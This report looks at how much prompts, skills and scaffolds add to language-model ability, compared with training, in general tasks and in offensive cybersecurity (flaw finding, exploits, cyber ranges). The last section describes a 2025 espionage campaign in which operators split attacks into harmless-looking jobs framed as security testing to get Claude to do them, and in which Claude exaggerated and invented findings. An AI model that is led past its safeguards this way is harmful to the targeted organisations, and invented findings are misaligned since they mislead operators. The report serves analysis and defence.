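A technique's gain can vary widely between tasks. Toolformer, a small model that researchers taught to use a calculator, a search engine and a translator, had a gain above 20 on factual and mathematical questions but showed no significant improvement on translation. Published figures probably also overstate gains, because researchers tend to choose tests on which their methods do well. It would therefore be a mistake to equate skills in general with a single multiple of training compute.

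The measure is undefined when extra training would not help at all. When a skill supplies a local fact, such as the rain gauge rule, the comparison curve is flat, so no C′ exists. Davidson and colleagues note the same problem with scaffolds that let a model run code or browse the web, since a bare model can't do either, however large it is.

Newer models have also made the curves less reliable. Until late 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, as on all later stages. Then they found ways to get more from the later stages. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, OpenAI focused on those stages because they brought better returns. Because GPT-5 used less training compute, a curve fitted to older models would predict that it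 was weaker than GPT-4.5.

Many companies keep their compute figures secret. Because of this, Epoch AI could not estimate a gain for Google's Gemini models, and it is hard to convert the SkillsBench results into compute.

### Better prompts or better weights?

Researchers also compare the two gains more directly, without a curve. They take one model, improve its prompt in one experiment and its weights in another, and test both versions on the same tasks. They usually improve the weights with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

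*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) did this with Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model. The program it describes, also called GEPA, improves prompts by trial and error. It runs the model on a few practice tasks, then has a language model read a record of the run, including any error messages, and revise the prompt. If the new prompt scores better on those tasks, GEPA tests it on a larger set. It keeps every prompt that does best on at least one task, because always building on the prompt with the best overall score tends to stop producing improvements.

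Reinforcement learning had 24,000 attempts on each test. GEPA had between 1,839 and 7,051. The scores, out of 100, were:

| Test | Kind of task | Original | Reinforcement learning | GEPA prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Questions that need several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| IFBench | Following precise instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| HoVer | Checking claims against documents | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
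| PUPA | Getting outside help without revealing private data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition maths | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | Mixed maths | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| Average | | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

The improved prompts won on five of the six tests. Agrawal and colleagues argue that there is more to learn from text than from a score. Reinforcement learning uses only a number for each attempt, while GEPA can also use an explanation of what went wrong. GEPA also works on models whose weights the user cannot change. It raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini from 53.0 to 65.2.

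*Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026), a later study that shares GEPA's lead author, instead found larger gains from reinforcement learning than from a GEPA prompt. It again used Qwen3 8B. On CodeIO, which asks what a program will output, the model started at 22.8% and reached 30.2% with a GEPA prompt and 41.4% with reinforcement learning. On a harder version of HoVer, it started at 2.6% and reached 10.1% with the prompt and 19.7% with reinforcement learning.

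The tasks differ, but the number of training attempts probably explains much of the disagreement. Reinforcement learning had used about 280,000 attempts by the point of comparison on CodeIO, nearly 12 times as many as in the GEPA study. Changing the text seems to produce the easy improvements quickly, while changing the weights produces larger gains if someone can pay for enough attempts.

Tiwari and colleagues also tried combining prompt optimisation with weight training. When they optimised the prompt once and then trained the weights with that prompt in place, the model did no better than with training alone, apparently because training had taught it whatever the prompt supplied. Alternating between the two methods worked better, reaching 43.7% on CodeIO and 22.9% on the harder HoVer. Optimising a prompt after training also helped, raising a trained model from 16.4% to 19.3% in a separate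 test on the harder HoVer. In maths, almost all the improvement came from the weights, though the model in that experiment was unusually poor at following instructions.

Longer texts can hold more information. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had a model use its own attempts to build a "playbook", a growing list of strategies, facts and common mistakes. On AppWorld, which tests agents on everyday apps such as email, the playbook raised DeepSeek-V3.1's score from 42.4% to 59.4%, while a GEPA prompt raised it to 46.4%. The playbook took 357 attempts to build, and the GEPA prompt took 1,434. Zhang and colleagues did not compare the playbook with reinforcement learning.

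Such texts can also lower accuracy. In an earlier method, a model rewrote all its notes at every step. One rewrite cut them from 18,282 tokens to 122, and accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model had scored with no notes. The playbook method avoids this by changing one item at a time, but it still needs reliable feedback. On one finance test, a playbook the model built without access to correct answers lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 67.3%. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a successor that also improves the skills an agent uses to build its context. The playbook method needed 4.8 times as many attempts as this successor.

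### Is it the text, or more running time?

A prompt or scaffold can raise a score just by making the model work longer. Every token a model reads or writes takes computation, called inference compute, and using more of it often improves results even without new instructions. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), scaffolds that scored higher on a set of puzzle games also used more tokens. The extra tokens may have raised the scores, but the better agents may also have used more tokens because they cleared more levels and kept playing.

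A fair test gives the plain model as many tokens as the enhanced one. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reviewed nine studies of systems in which several copies of a model work together. The group beat a single attempt by one model in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of them the advantage disappeared once the single model could also make several attempts.

In data from Choi and colleagues, averaged over 14 pairings of models and tests, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time. A simple majority vote among five copies was right 74.7% of the time, but after the copies debated, the result was right only 71.5% of the time. The extra attempts therefore added nearly 8 points, and the debate took away about 3. Comparing the debate only with a single attempt would make it seem to have added 4.5 points.

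Keeping the budget equal across systems is difficult. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) matched the number of thinking tokens requested for each system because the model provider's reported counts were unreliable.

A skill often gives a model new information, which copies of the model that have all read the same question can't give each other. It can also save tokens. In *SCAFFOLD* (2026), a web agent with a library of reusable skills used about 79,000 tokens per successful task, while two other agents used 118,000 and 224,000. It also succeeded more often when all the agents had the same limit on actions. *AgentSpec* (2026) likewise found that scaffolds with similar token budgets could get very different results.

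When a skill makes an agent use more tokens, the extra tokens probably account for little of the skill's benefit. In *Agent Skill Evolution*, token use rose by at most 57%. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested agents with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and found that, on long runs, each tenfold increase helped no more than the one before. If ten times the tokens added 10 points, 57% more would add about 2. This estimate is rough because *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that the benefit of extra tokens varies sharply from one test to another.

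The most direct evidence comes from *Where Should a Stuck Agent Spend Its Next Tokens?* (Lyu, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked six models to repair 194 short programs that a model had got wrong. Before the repairs, they gave the models every combination of three kinds of help: a written specification of what the program should do, a chance to write out an analysis and a plan, and the results of running some tests. This let them measure what each kind of help added.

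The specification raised the share of hidden tests that the repaired programs passed by 6 to 14 points, depending on the model. Irrelevant text of the same length had no effect. Letting the models write a plan added 13.1 points at first, but this gain fell to 0.7 points as the models became more capable. Test results added at most 3 points.

Lyu and colleagues then repeated the experiment on 126 failed repairs to real software projects, where adding a specification raised scores by 5 to 10 points. Telling the model only where to change the code did not help. Telling it only what the code should do gave about half the benefit of telling it both. The specifications were written by a language model that had been shown the correct repair, so the result shows how much the right text helps an agent, but not how easily someone could write that text without already knowing the answer.

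## Can a strong model's ability be passed to a weaker one as text?

A strong model, or a human expert, can write down how to do a task in a file for a weaker model to read. How much of the ability transfers depends on the task. A small model with good instructions sometimes beats a much larger one without them. But weak models often miss steps that the writer left out as obvious, and instructions don't much help a model that cannot carry them out.

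### Small models with good instructions

In the first version of SkillsBench, Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 27.7% of the time with curated skills, while the larger Opus 4.5 passed 22.0% of the time without them. Similarly, in version 1.1, MiniMax M2.7 scored 34.9% with skills, while the stronger GLM 5.1 scored 32.7% without them. Li and colleagues conclude that skills can partly make up for a weaker model.

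People wrote those skills, so these results show an expert's knowledge being passed to a small model. They also compare a small model that has the skills with a large one that doesn't. With the same skills as Haiku, Opus 4.5 scored 45.3%. The skills helped both models but widened the gap between them from 11.0 points to 17.6.

*WikiSkill* (Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with skills that models wrote from their own practice runs. Averaged over five benchmarks, a Qwen model with 9 billion weights scored 47.4% with skills, while one with 27 billion weights scored 39.4% without them. The larger model scored 63.3% with skills of its own.

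### Skills written by frontier models

Several experiments have given skills written by a frontier model to other models. In *SkillCraft* (2026), Gemini, GLM and MiniMax models had a 100% success rate with skills made by Claude, though on only eight tasks. *CoEvoSkills* (2026) describes a system that Claude Opus 4.6 used to write skills for SkillsBench tasks. Those skills raised six other models' scores by about 35 to 44 points, more than twice the average gain from the benchmark's human-written skills. The benefit depends on how the strong model writes the skills. *OpenSkill* (2026) tested three methods of generating skills with Opus 4.6 on four weaker models. Skills from two of the methods helped, but skills from the third made the models perform worse than they did without any.

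The best-known demonstration is Hugging Face's *We got Claude to teach open models how to write CUDA kernels!* (2026). A CUDA kernel is a small program that runs on an Nvidia graphics processor, and writing a fast one takes specialist knowledge. Claude Opus 4.5 first built a kernel while people checked its work and supplied links to documentation. Claude can then turn the record of such a session into a skill. The example skill in the post is only about 520 tokens long and covers details such as project layout and settings for particular chips. With it, a version of the open-weight model GLM-4.7-Flash went from 40% to 85% on the accompanying tests. The open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking also became more accurate, but some open models did not improve, and some models used more tokens with the skill.

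Those tests are weak evidence that the models learned to write kernels. Claude wrote the test questions, and an answer to the sample questions in the post only has to contain a certain piece of text to pass. One question asks for a configuration file for Nvidia's H100 chip, and the answer must contain "9.0", a number that appears in the skill, so a model could pass by copying it. A follow-up post, Hugging Face's *Custom Kernels for All from Codex and Claude*, reports complete, working kernels, but Codex and Claude wrote them.

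A gain from a skill written by a strong model also doesn't prove that the strong model's ability caused it. Tang and colleagues had a Qwen model with 4 billion weights write a skill for a set of maths problems. That skill raised the score of the much larger Gemma-4-31B from 33.9% to 73.1%, while a skill written by Gemini 3.5 Flash raised it to 61.8%. The small model had found a useful approach by trial and error, and a stronger model could make better use of it.

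A skill that helps a weaker model can hurt a stronger one, although Hugging Face's post claims that such skills "will definitely work on stronger ones". In the same study, the 4-billion-weight model's spreadsheet skill helped the model that wrote it but cut Gemini's score from 50.5% to 18.1%. The skill was full of workarounds for a small model's mistakes, such as keeping each command to one line. These stopped Gemini from writing complete scripts, and the extra checks used up its allowed steps.

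### Steps the skill leaves out

Skills are more likely to lower a weak model's performance than a strong one's. Chen and colleagues found that skills lowered scores on 7% of tasks for Opus 4.6 and on 25% for Qwen3-30B. In another test, they removed a software library that a skill needed, and the skill had no instructions for handling this. Opus identified and installed the missing library and finished every run, while two Qwen models succeeded only 33% to 67% of the time.

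*Skill Transfer* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took public skills that already helped a strong model, including Anthropic's spreadsheet skill, and gave them unchanged to weaker models. In six of eight set-ups, the weaker model did worse with the skill than without it. The skill didn't mention inspecting a spreadsheet before editing it or checking it again afterward, and the weak agent left out these steps, while a strong agent would do them anyway.

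The researchers then repaired the skills without changing the models:

1. The strong and weak agents attempt the same 20 practice tasks with the same skill. Tasks that the strong agent cannot solve within five attempts are dropped.
2. A language model turns each run into a list of steps and labels each step by its role, such as setting up, doing the main work, checking it or recovering from an error.
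3. A second agent compares the lists. It looks for steps that the weak agent missed, did badly, did in the wrong order or added by mistake, and for cases where it opened the wrong skill.
4. A third agent edits the skill. A missing check becomes a required step, for example, and a harmful habit becomes a prohibition.
5. The weak agent tries again with the new skill. After up to six rounds, the version that does best on 30 separate tasks becomes the final one.

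The pass rates on new tasks, in percent, were:

| Weaker model | Kind of task | No skill | Original skill | Repaired skill | Strong model, original skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | Spreadsheets | 15.5 | 25.5 | 48.5 | 67.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Questions on long documents | 17.1 | 8.6 | 18.6 | 57.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Data analysis | 74.7 | 68.7 | 80.7 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Spreadsheets | 48.0 | 39.5 | 51.5 | 67.5 |
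| GPT-5.4 mini | Questions on long documents | 21.4 | 14.3 | 30.0 | 57.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Data analysis | 77.3 | 81.3 | 86.0 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Spreadsheets | 22.0 | 15.5 | 26.0 | 59.5 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Data analysis | 19.3 | 7.3 | 22.0 | 74.0 |

The strong model was GPT-5.4 for the GPT rows and Qwen3.5-122B for the Qwen rows. The repaired skill beat the original every time, and GPT-5.4 mini caught up with GPT-5.4 on data analysis. The gains are smaller when compared with the scores without any skill. Only one is above 10 points, and four are 4 points or less, which could be due to chance. On long documents, GPT-4.1 mini answered one more question out of 70 correctly with the repaired skill than with no skill.

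### The model as a ceiling

Making the missing steps explicit also helped the strong model. When GPT-5.4 used the spreadsheet skill that had been repaired for GPT-4.1 mini, its score rose from 67.5% to 76.5%, probably because it had been doing some of those steps inconsistently. GPT-4.1 mini scored 48.5% with the same file, so the remaining 28-point gap comes from the models.

Lan and colleagues also measured how closely the weak agent's procedure matched the strong agent's. They lined up the two lists of steps in the cheapest way possible. A pair of steps costs nothing if both the role and the specific technique match, 0.5 if only the role matches, 0.75 if only the technique matches, and 1 if neither does. A step without a partner also costs 1. Then

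distance = total cost / (steps in the strong run + steps in the weak run)

Two five-step runs with a total cost of 4 are therefore 0.4 apart, and identical procedures are 0 apart. Distances were generally shorter after repair, which Lan and colleagues see as a sign that the weak agents had picked up the strong agent's procedure. But copying the procedure was not enough on its own. On spreadsheets, the original skill cut GPT-5.4 mini's distance from the strong agent from 0.227 to 0.111, yet the model's pass rate fell by 8.5 points.

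The wording of a skill also affects how much it helps a weaker model. In *Skill is Not One-Size-Fits-All*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wrote the same advice at three levels of detail for ALFWorld, a household text game. Qwen3-8B passed 32.1% of the time with no skill and did worse with all three versions, because the advice led it to deliberate when it would otherwise have acted directly. Qwen3-8B reached 57.9% after a stronger model rewrote the skills for it through repeated trials. The same process brought Qwen3-4B to only 31.4%, slightly below the 8B model's score with no skill.

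These repairs need a strong model and a supply of tasks with checkable answers. Without them, a downloaded skill written for a frontier model will probably help a small open-weight model much less, and may make it perform worse than it would with no skill.

### How this differs from distillation

Distillation is the usual way to pass ability from one model to another. A developer collects many of a strong model's outputs and trains a weaker model on them, which takes computing power and access to the weaker model's weights. According to Lawfare, Anthropic said that Chinese laboratories had generated 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini.

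Writing a skill takes far fewer resources than training a model, and it requires no training itself. Hugging Face started from a single working session. In the Skill Transfer study, the strong agent made at most 100 attempts at the practice tasks for each skill, although language models also did the comparing and editing.

The difference in scale makes this kind of transfer harder to detect than distillation. A provider can look for huge volumes of requests and groups of linked accounts, but a customer who finishes a job and asks the model to write down the method looks like any other customer. Anthropic even offers a skill for creating skills. Once the file exists, people can use it with an open-weight model on their own computers, out of the original provider's sight. A reviewer can at least read a published skill, while the effects of distillation are spread through a model's weights.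 Proving that a model wrote the skill is harder, especially after a person has edited it.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of industrial-scale distillation. WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) summarises the advisory's definition of distillation as training a lesser model on a more advanced one's outputs. The agencies said the companies had obtained billions of tokens through millions of requests, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* reports the agencies' allegation that the companies extracted capabilities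 "with the purpose of training their own" models, and adds that distillation is also a legitimate research technique.

That definition does not cover a skill that a model reads but never trains on. A company that sent millions of requests to build a huge skill library would come closer to the conduct the agencies describe, because they also object to systematically extracting capabilities. But an advisory does not itself prohibit anything.

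OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use restrict distillation for building competing models, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). A customer who has Claude write a skill for handling invoices is not building a competing model, even if an open-weight model later uses the file. A company that sold a rival agent with thousands of Claude-written skills would be a harder case. Either way, the terms are a contract with the account holder, so they give the provider little power over someone else who downloads the skill later.

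### Which abilities travel as text

Fixed procedures are the easiest ability to pass on, especially when a skill can turn them into code. *SKILL-DISCO* (Guo, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to turn successful ALFWorld runs into five small programs. One common routine is to go to each possible place, open it if it opens, look for the object and take it. With these programs, Qwen3.5-9B's score rose from 54.5% to 98.5%, above the 96.3% GPT-4o scored without them. A single call could replace up to 33 actions, which left the small model far fewer decisions to make. On realistic websites, where tasks are less repetitive, the same method raised its score only from 21.2% to 23.9%. Guo and colleagues say the method offers no benefit for tasks such as reading comprehension, which have no procedure to turn into code.

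A skill can also help a model do well on a particular kind of test. In *Branch2Skill* (2026), a maths skill developed with GPT-5.4 raised the smaller GPT-5.4 mini's score by 21.6 points on problems from the same benchmark. A skill developed on one set of olympiad problems added only 2.8 points when the same model used it on a different set. The second starting score was much higher, which left less room to improve, but the contrast suggests that some of the large gains in maths come from learning how a test works.

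Skills for open-ended work transfer less well to weaker models. The spreadsheet skill in *Branch2Skill* added 31.8 points for GPT-5.5 and 10.7 for GPT-5.4 mini. In *SkillOpt* (2026), a spreadsheet skill made with GPT-5.4 added 9.4 points for GPT-5.4 mini and 3.0 for the still smaller GPT-5.4 nano.

Text does not make up well for a model's weakness at keeping track of a long task or drawing the right conclusion from evidence. Tang and colleagues' smallest model wrote a skill for searching long documents that raised the 27-billion-weight model's score by 10.8 points but slightly lowered its own. The smallest model lost track of the instructions partway through and went back to its usual way of reading. In *SkillEarth* (2026), a study of agents that analyse data about the Earth, skills improved how two models used their tools, but their final answers became less accurate in one of the tests.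 Lan and colleagues found that a skill can often fix a failure caused by a missing step, but rarely one caused by an ability the model lacks.

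## Do instructions and scaffolds add dangerous capability in cybersecurity and biology?

Better instructions and scaffolds can noticeably improve an agent's hacking ability without changing its weights, sometimes for less than $40. They help most with finding flaws in software. The big improvements in turning a flaw into a working attack have so far come from stronger models. In biology, nobody seems to have published a comparable experiment.

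### The same model with better instructions

Researchers often measure hacking ability with capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent must break into a deliberately flawed program or website and retrieve hidden text. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) examined how far an attacker with a small budget could improve an agent on such challenges without help from an expert or a stronger model. They argue that hacking suits this kind of self-improvement because an attacker usually knows at once whether an attempt has worked.

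They started with the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B-Coder in an existing scaffold and tried five methods. The first allowed more attempts, and the second allowed more steps per attempt. In the third, the model read the record of its last failure and added advice to the task prompt before trying again. In the fourth, it redesigned its own workflow, meaning the order in which it plans, reasons and uses tools. Only the fifth method changed the weights, by fine-tuning the model on 33 of its own successful runs.

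The original agent solved 58% of the 36 test challenges on a single attempt. Using eight hours of computing on an H100 chip, costing less than $36, Wei and colleagues raised that rate by more than 40% in relative terms, to above 81%. Rewriting the prompt worked best. Part of the gain comes from counting a challenge as solved if any of several attempts succeeded. But rewriting the prompt also beat the same number of attempts with an unchanged prompt, so the new text helped too.

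An attacker can retry like this only when the target resets, as a copy of a program on the attacker's own computer does. A live network may lock accounts or alert its owners after a few failures. The challenges also came from a competition for high school students, so the result shows how cheaply someone can improve an agent, but not how much the same methods would help a frontier model attack a real target.

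A second study is closer to a test of skills. Chacko, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Don't Help*, reanalysed 180 runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted 15 harder challenges with the same tools but different amounts of written guidance:

| Guidance in the context | Tokens | Runs that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of the tools only | 591 | 77.8 |
| Lessons from earlier attempts | 12,865 | 82.2 |
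| A general procedure and templates | 17,253 | 84.4 |
| All of the above, with an index | 36,001 | 86.7 |

The 8.9-point gain from the fullest guidance could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 6.8 points to a gain of 24.6, so it also includes the 16-point average from SkillsBench. The evidence is therefore too weak to support the study's title. Chacko and colleagues suggest that skills add little here because the tools give precise feedback within seconds, from which the agent can learn what a skill would have provided. They also accept that the agent may have had little room to improve because it already succeeded 78% of the time.

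*CTIFoundry* (2026), which describes a system for defenders, found that tools helped GPT-5.4 more than skills did. On threat intelligence tasks, which include matching reports of attacks to known weaknesses, the model scored 61.0 out of 100 in a basic scaffold, 67.2 with skills, 74.6 with specialised tools and 82.9 with both. Smaller models tended to neglect a skill in the system prompt but reliably followed the same text in the user's message.

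### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered so good at hacking that it gave access only to selected organisations. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major software, including a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, which became the main example, and a subtler 27-year-old one in OpenBSD.

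AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing such flaws, disputed how much of this depended on the model. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, argued that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model". Fort gave eight small or cheap models, most of them open-weight, the single function (a named block of code) that contained the FreeBSD flaw, along with some context. All eight found the flaw. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. One open-weight model explained it fully, another explained it partly, and one declared the code sound.

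Fort also tested seven of the models on the repaired FreeBSD code. Only one correctly classified it as safe in every run. Five reported a flaw in most or all runs, using incorrect technical arguments. This weakens the first result considerably, since a model that flags all code as dangerous would also have scored eight out of eight.

False alarms matter far more in a search than in a test on one function. FreeBSD's kernel, the core of the operating system, has about 35,000 files. Suppose one file is flawed, and a scanner always catches the flaw but also flags 5% of the other files. It would produce one correct report and about 1,750 false ones, which somebody would have to sort through. Picking out the right function beforehand removes nearly all of that work. Fort concedes that these results are an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous search, but argues that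 a good scaffold can narrow the search.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) measured the effect of narrowing directly. Semgrep, which also sells security software, ran five models eight times each, first on the whole file containing each flaw and then on only the function containing it. No model gave a fully correct answer for either flaw when given the whole file. When given only the function, all three closed models identified the FreeBSD flaw in every run.

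A third security company got much better results from whole files. In Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, Claude Opus 4.6 found both flaws in all three runs, although it had missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs. Vidoc had the model plan how to divide the file into pieces, then sent a separate agent to examine each piece. The two companies' prompts and tools differed in other ways, but the division probably explains much of the improvement, because it gives the model one function at a time without a person having to choose which one.

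Vidoc's results also show that a scaffold doesn't make models interchangeable. With the same workflow, GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw every time but never found the OpenBSD one. Both models made only partial progress on two other flaws from Anthropic's announcement. Someone still had to tell the models which file to read.

### Searching a whole codebase

AISLE's next experiment removed that help. Fort, in *System Over Model*, describes a simple scanner that sends every file in a codebase through three stages:

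1. A model writes a security briefing on the file, such as where data from outside enters it.
2. The model looks for flaws, with the briefing and examples of common kinds of flaw in its context.
3. Several rounds of review try to rule out false alarms, and a final call to a model decides the doubtful cases.

Fort ran the scanner on the whole FreeBSD kernel with GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time. Hundreds of reports passed the review. Fort and some coding assistants then examined the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores, and several were real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one of them, and the project's security team was still investigating another, about 26 years old. All the experiments in the post, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost less than $100.

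The scan therefore found real, previously unknown bugs, but Fort tested the flagship flaw separately, by giving the scanner the old file that contained it. Six models each found it in at least one of three runs. Fort reasons that the scanner would also have found the flaw in a larger search, because it examines each file separately. That is fair for detection, but it doesn't show that the flaw would have ranked among the top 30 or 40 reports.

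The file test does offer a useful comparison of scaffolds. When Fort simply asked the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20b about the repaired function, the model wrongly reported a flaw in all three runs. Inside the scanner, it cleared the repaired file in all three runs and still caught the original flaw in two of three. The tasks weren't identical, but the review stages appear to have prevented most of the model's false alarms.

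The independent researcher clearbluejar then tried the scanner on about 50 related FreeBSD files, using two open-weight models small enough for a home computer. *System Over Model, Tested* reports that both models seemed to miss the flagship flaw at first. When the researcher reran the scanner on just the file with the flaw, Gemma 4 31B found it all 17 times. GPT-OSS-20b had originally spotted the flaw but dropped it in the review stage. When the researcher repeated that stage, the finding survived 11 times out of 14.

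False alarms were again the bigger problem. Gemma's scan of the 50 files produced 30 reports. The researcher read them all, and only one described a real defect, which was not the flagship flaw. The researcher then added a stage in which the same model checked whether an attacker could reach the suspect code. This cut the reports from 30 to 5 for Gemma and from 21 to 4 for GPT-OSS-20b. When the researcher fed in the flagship finding, the new stage kept it in all five trials. However, neither replication had a small model start with the whole kernel and end with a short list that included the flagship flaw.

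AISLE's commercial system has a good record on live software. Fort's *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days* reported that three of the eight FreeBSD security advisories in April 2026 came from AISLE and three from an Anthropic researcher using Claude. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* reported that AISLE had found six of 18 recent flaws in curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, and Mythos Preview had found one. But AISLE combines proprietary models with open ones that it has fine-tuned on its own expertise, and a human researcher worked with the system on FreeBSD. So these counts show that Mythos had competition, but not how much of AISLE's success came from the scaffold.

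The largest reported scaffold effect comes from Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026), which tested models on four codebases with 144 known flaws that let one user reach another user's data. GPT-5.6 Sol was run in three scaffolds, and it found 6.5 times as many flaws in the best one as in the worst. Mythos found 20 of the 144 flaws (13.9%), while Claude Opus 5 with a standard prompt found 38.2%.

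That ranking puts Mythos at a disadvantage because Semgrep could run it only inside Anthropic's own security product, which looks for many other kinds of flaw, and Semgrep scored those results by a different method. Semgrep also sells one of the three scaffolds. It says that its rule for matching reports to known flaws affected the numbers enough to justify rerunning the tests. Still, a 6.5-fold difference for one model is hard to explain by scoring alone.

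### Building exploits

After finding a flaw, an attacker still needs an exploit, a program or input that uses the flaw to make the software do something its makers never intended. In AISLE's first experiment, small models reasoned well about how an exploit might work, but Fort did not have them build or run one. The evidence for a large jump in model ability is strongest for building and running exploits.

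Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some early comparisons found the two models about equal, partly because they used an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored near the maximum on the older tests.

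Epoch AI reached no such clear answer about finding flaws. Among 21 large organisations, reports of serious flaws in May 2026 were 262% above the 2025 average. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free usage to find them, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. Epoch AI thinks Mythos is better at finding flaws mostly because it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws matter. Finding and exploiting flaws are connected, since a model that can write an exploit can use it to check that a suspected flaw is real.

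Two tests show how much models can differ. In an Anthropic test, Opus 4.6 wrote working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 when Anthropic reran the experiment. British and American government institutes later tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, it achieved full exploits on none of 41 tasks based on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the strongest models in the comparison averaged 20. CAISI, the American institute, calls the results preliminary and says it switched off the safeguards on the US models.

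AISLE and its imitators have shown that cheap models can find serious flaws when a scaffold narrows the search and filters the results. Anthropic and Epoch AI have shown that a stronger model is far better at turning known flaws into attacks. These findings are compatible. AISLE has not tested whether a scaffold can give a small model the exploit-writing ability of Mythos, and Vidoc's results contradict the claim that only Mythos could find the flaws in Anthropic's announcement. A better experiment would run weak and strong models in the same set of scaffolds and score both discovery and exploitation.

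### Network attacks and token budgets

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests longer attacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, completed 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

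These scores depend on how long AISI lets an agent work. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that success rises by roughly the same number of points each time the token budget doubles. Agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and an average run with the larger budget cost about $10. To work for that long, the agents needed a scaffold that condensed earlier steps to fit the context window. AISI could not precisely separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's, but with the same type of scaffold, newer models made better use of the extra tokens than older ones.

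Headline figures depend heavily on the token budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For frontier models in mid-2026, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised that estimate from about 2 hours to 14. No model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI also notes that its simple scaffold understates what a model could do with a better one. Someone with a good scaffold and a large token budget may therefore get much more out of a model than its published score suggests.

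Newer models have since become too capable for those ranges to challenge them. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models solved the institute's hardest range in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. That range has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) says the fastest run cost about $50, but notes that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards.

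### The 2025 espionage campaign

A real attack had already shown what a scaffold could do with an older model. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, and had broken into a few of them. The group had built a framework that used the Model Context Protocol to connect Claude to ordinary security tools, many of them open source. It divided each operation into small jobs, passed them to separate Claude sessions and tracked the results.

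The wording of the instructions mattered as well as the software. The operators presented the work as legitimate security testing, and many of the small jobs looked harmless on their own. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. Claude exaggerated some findings and invented others, so the operators had to check its results.

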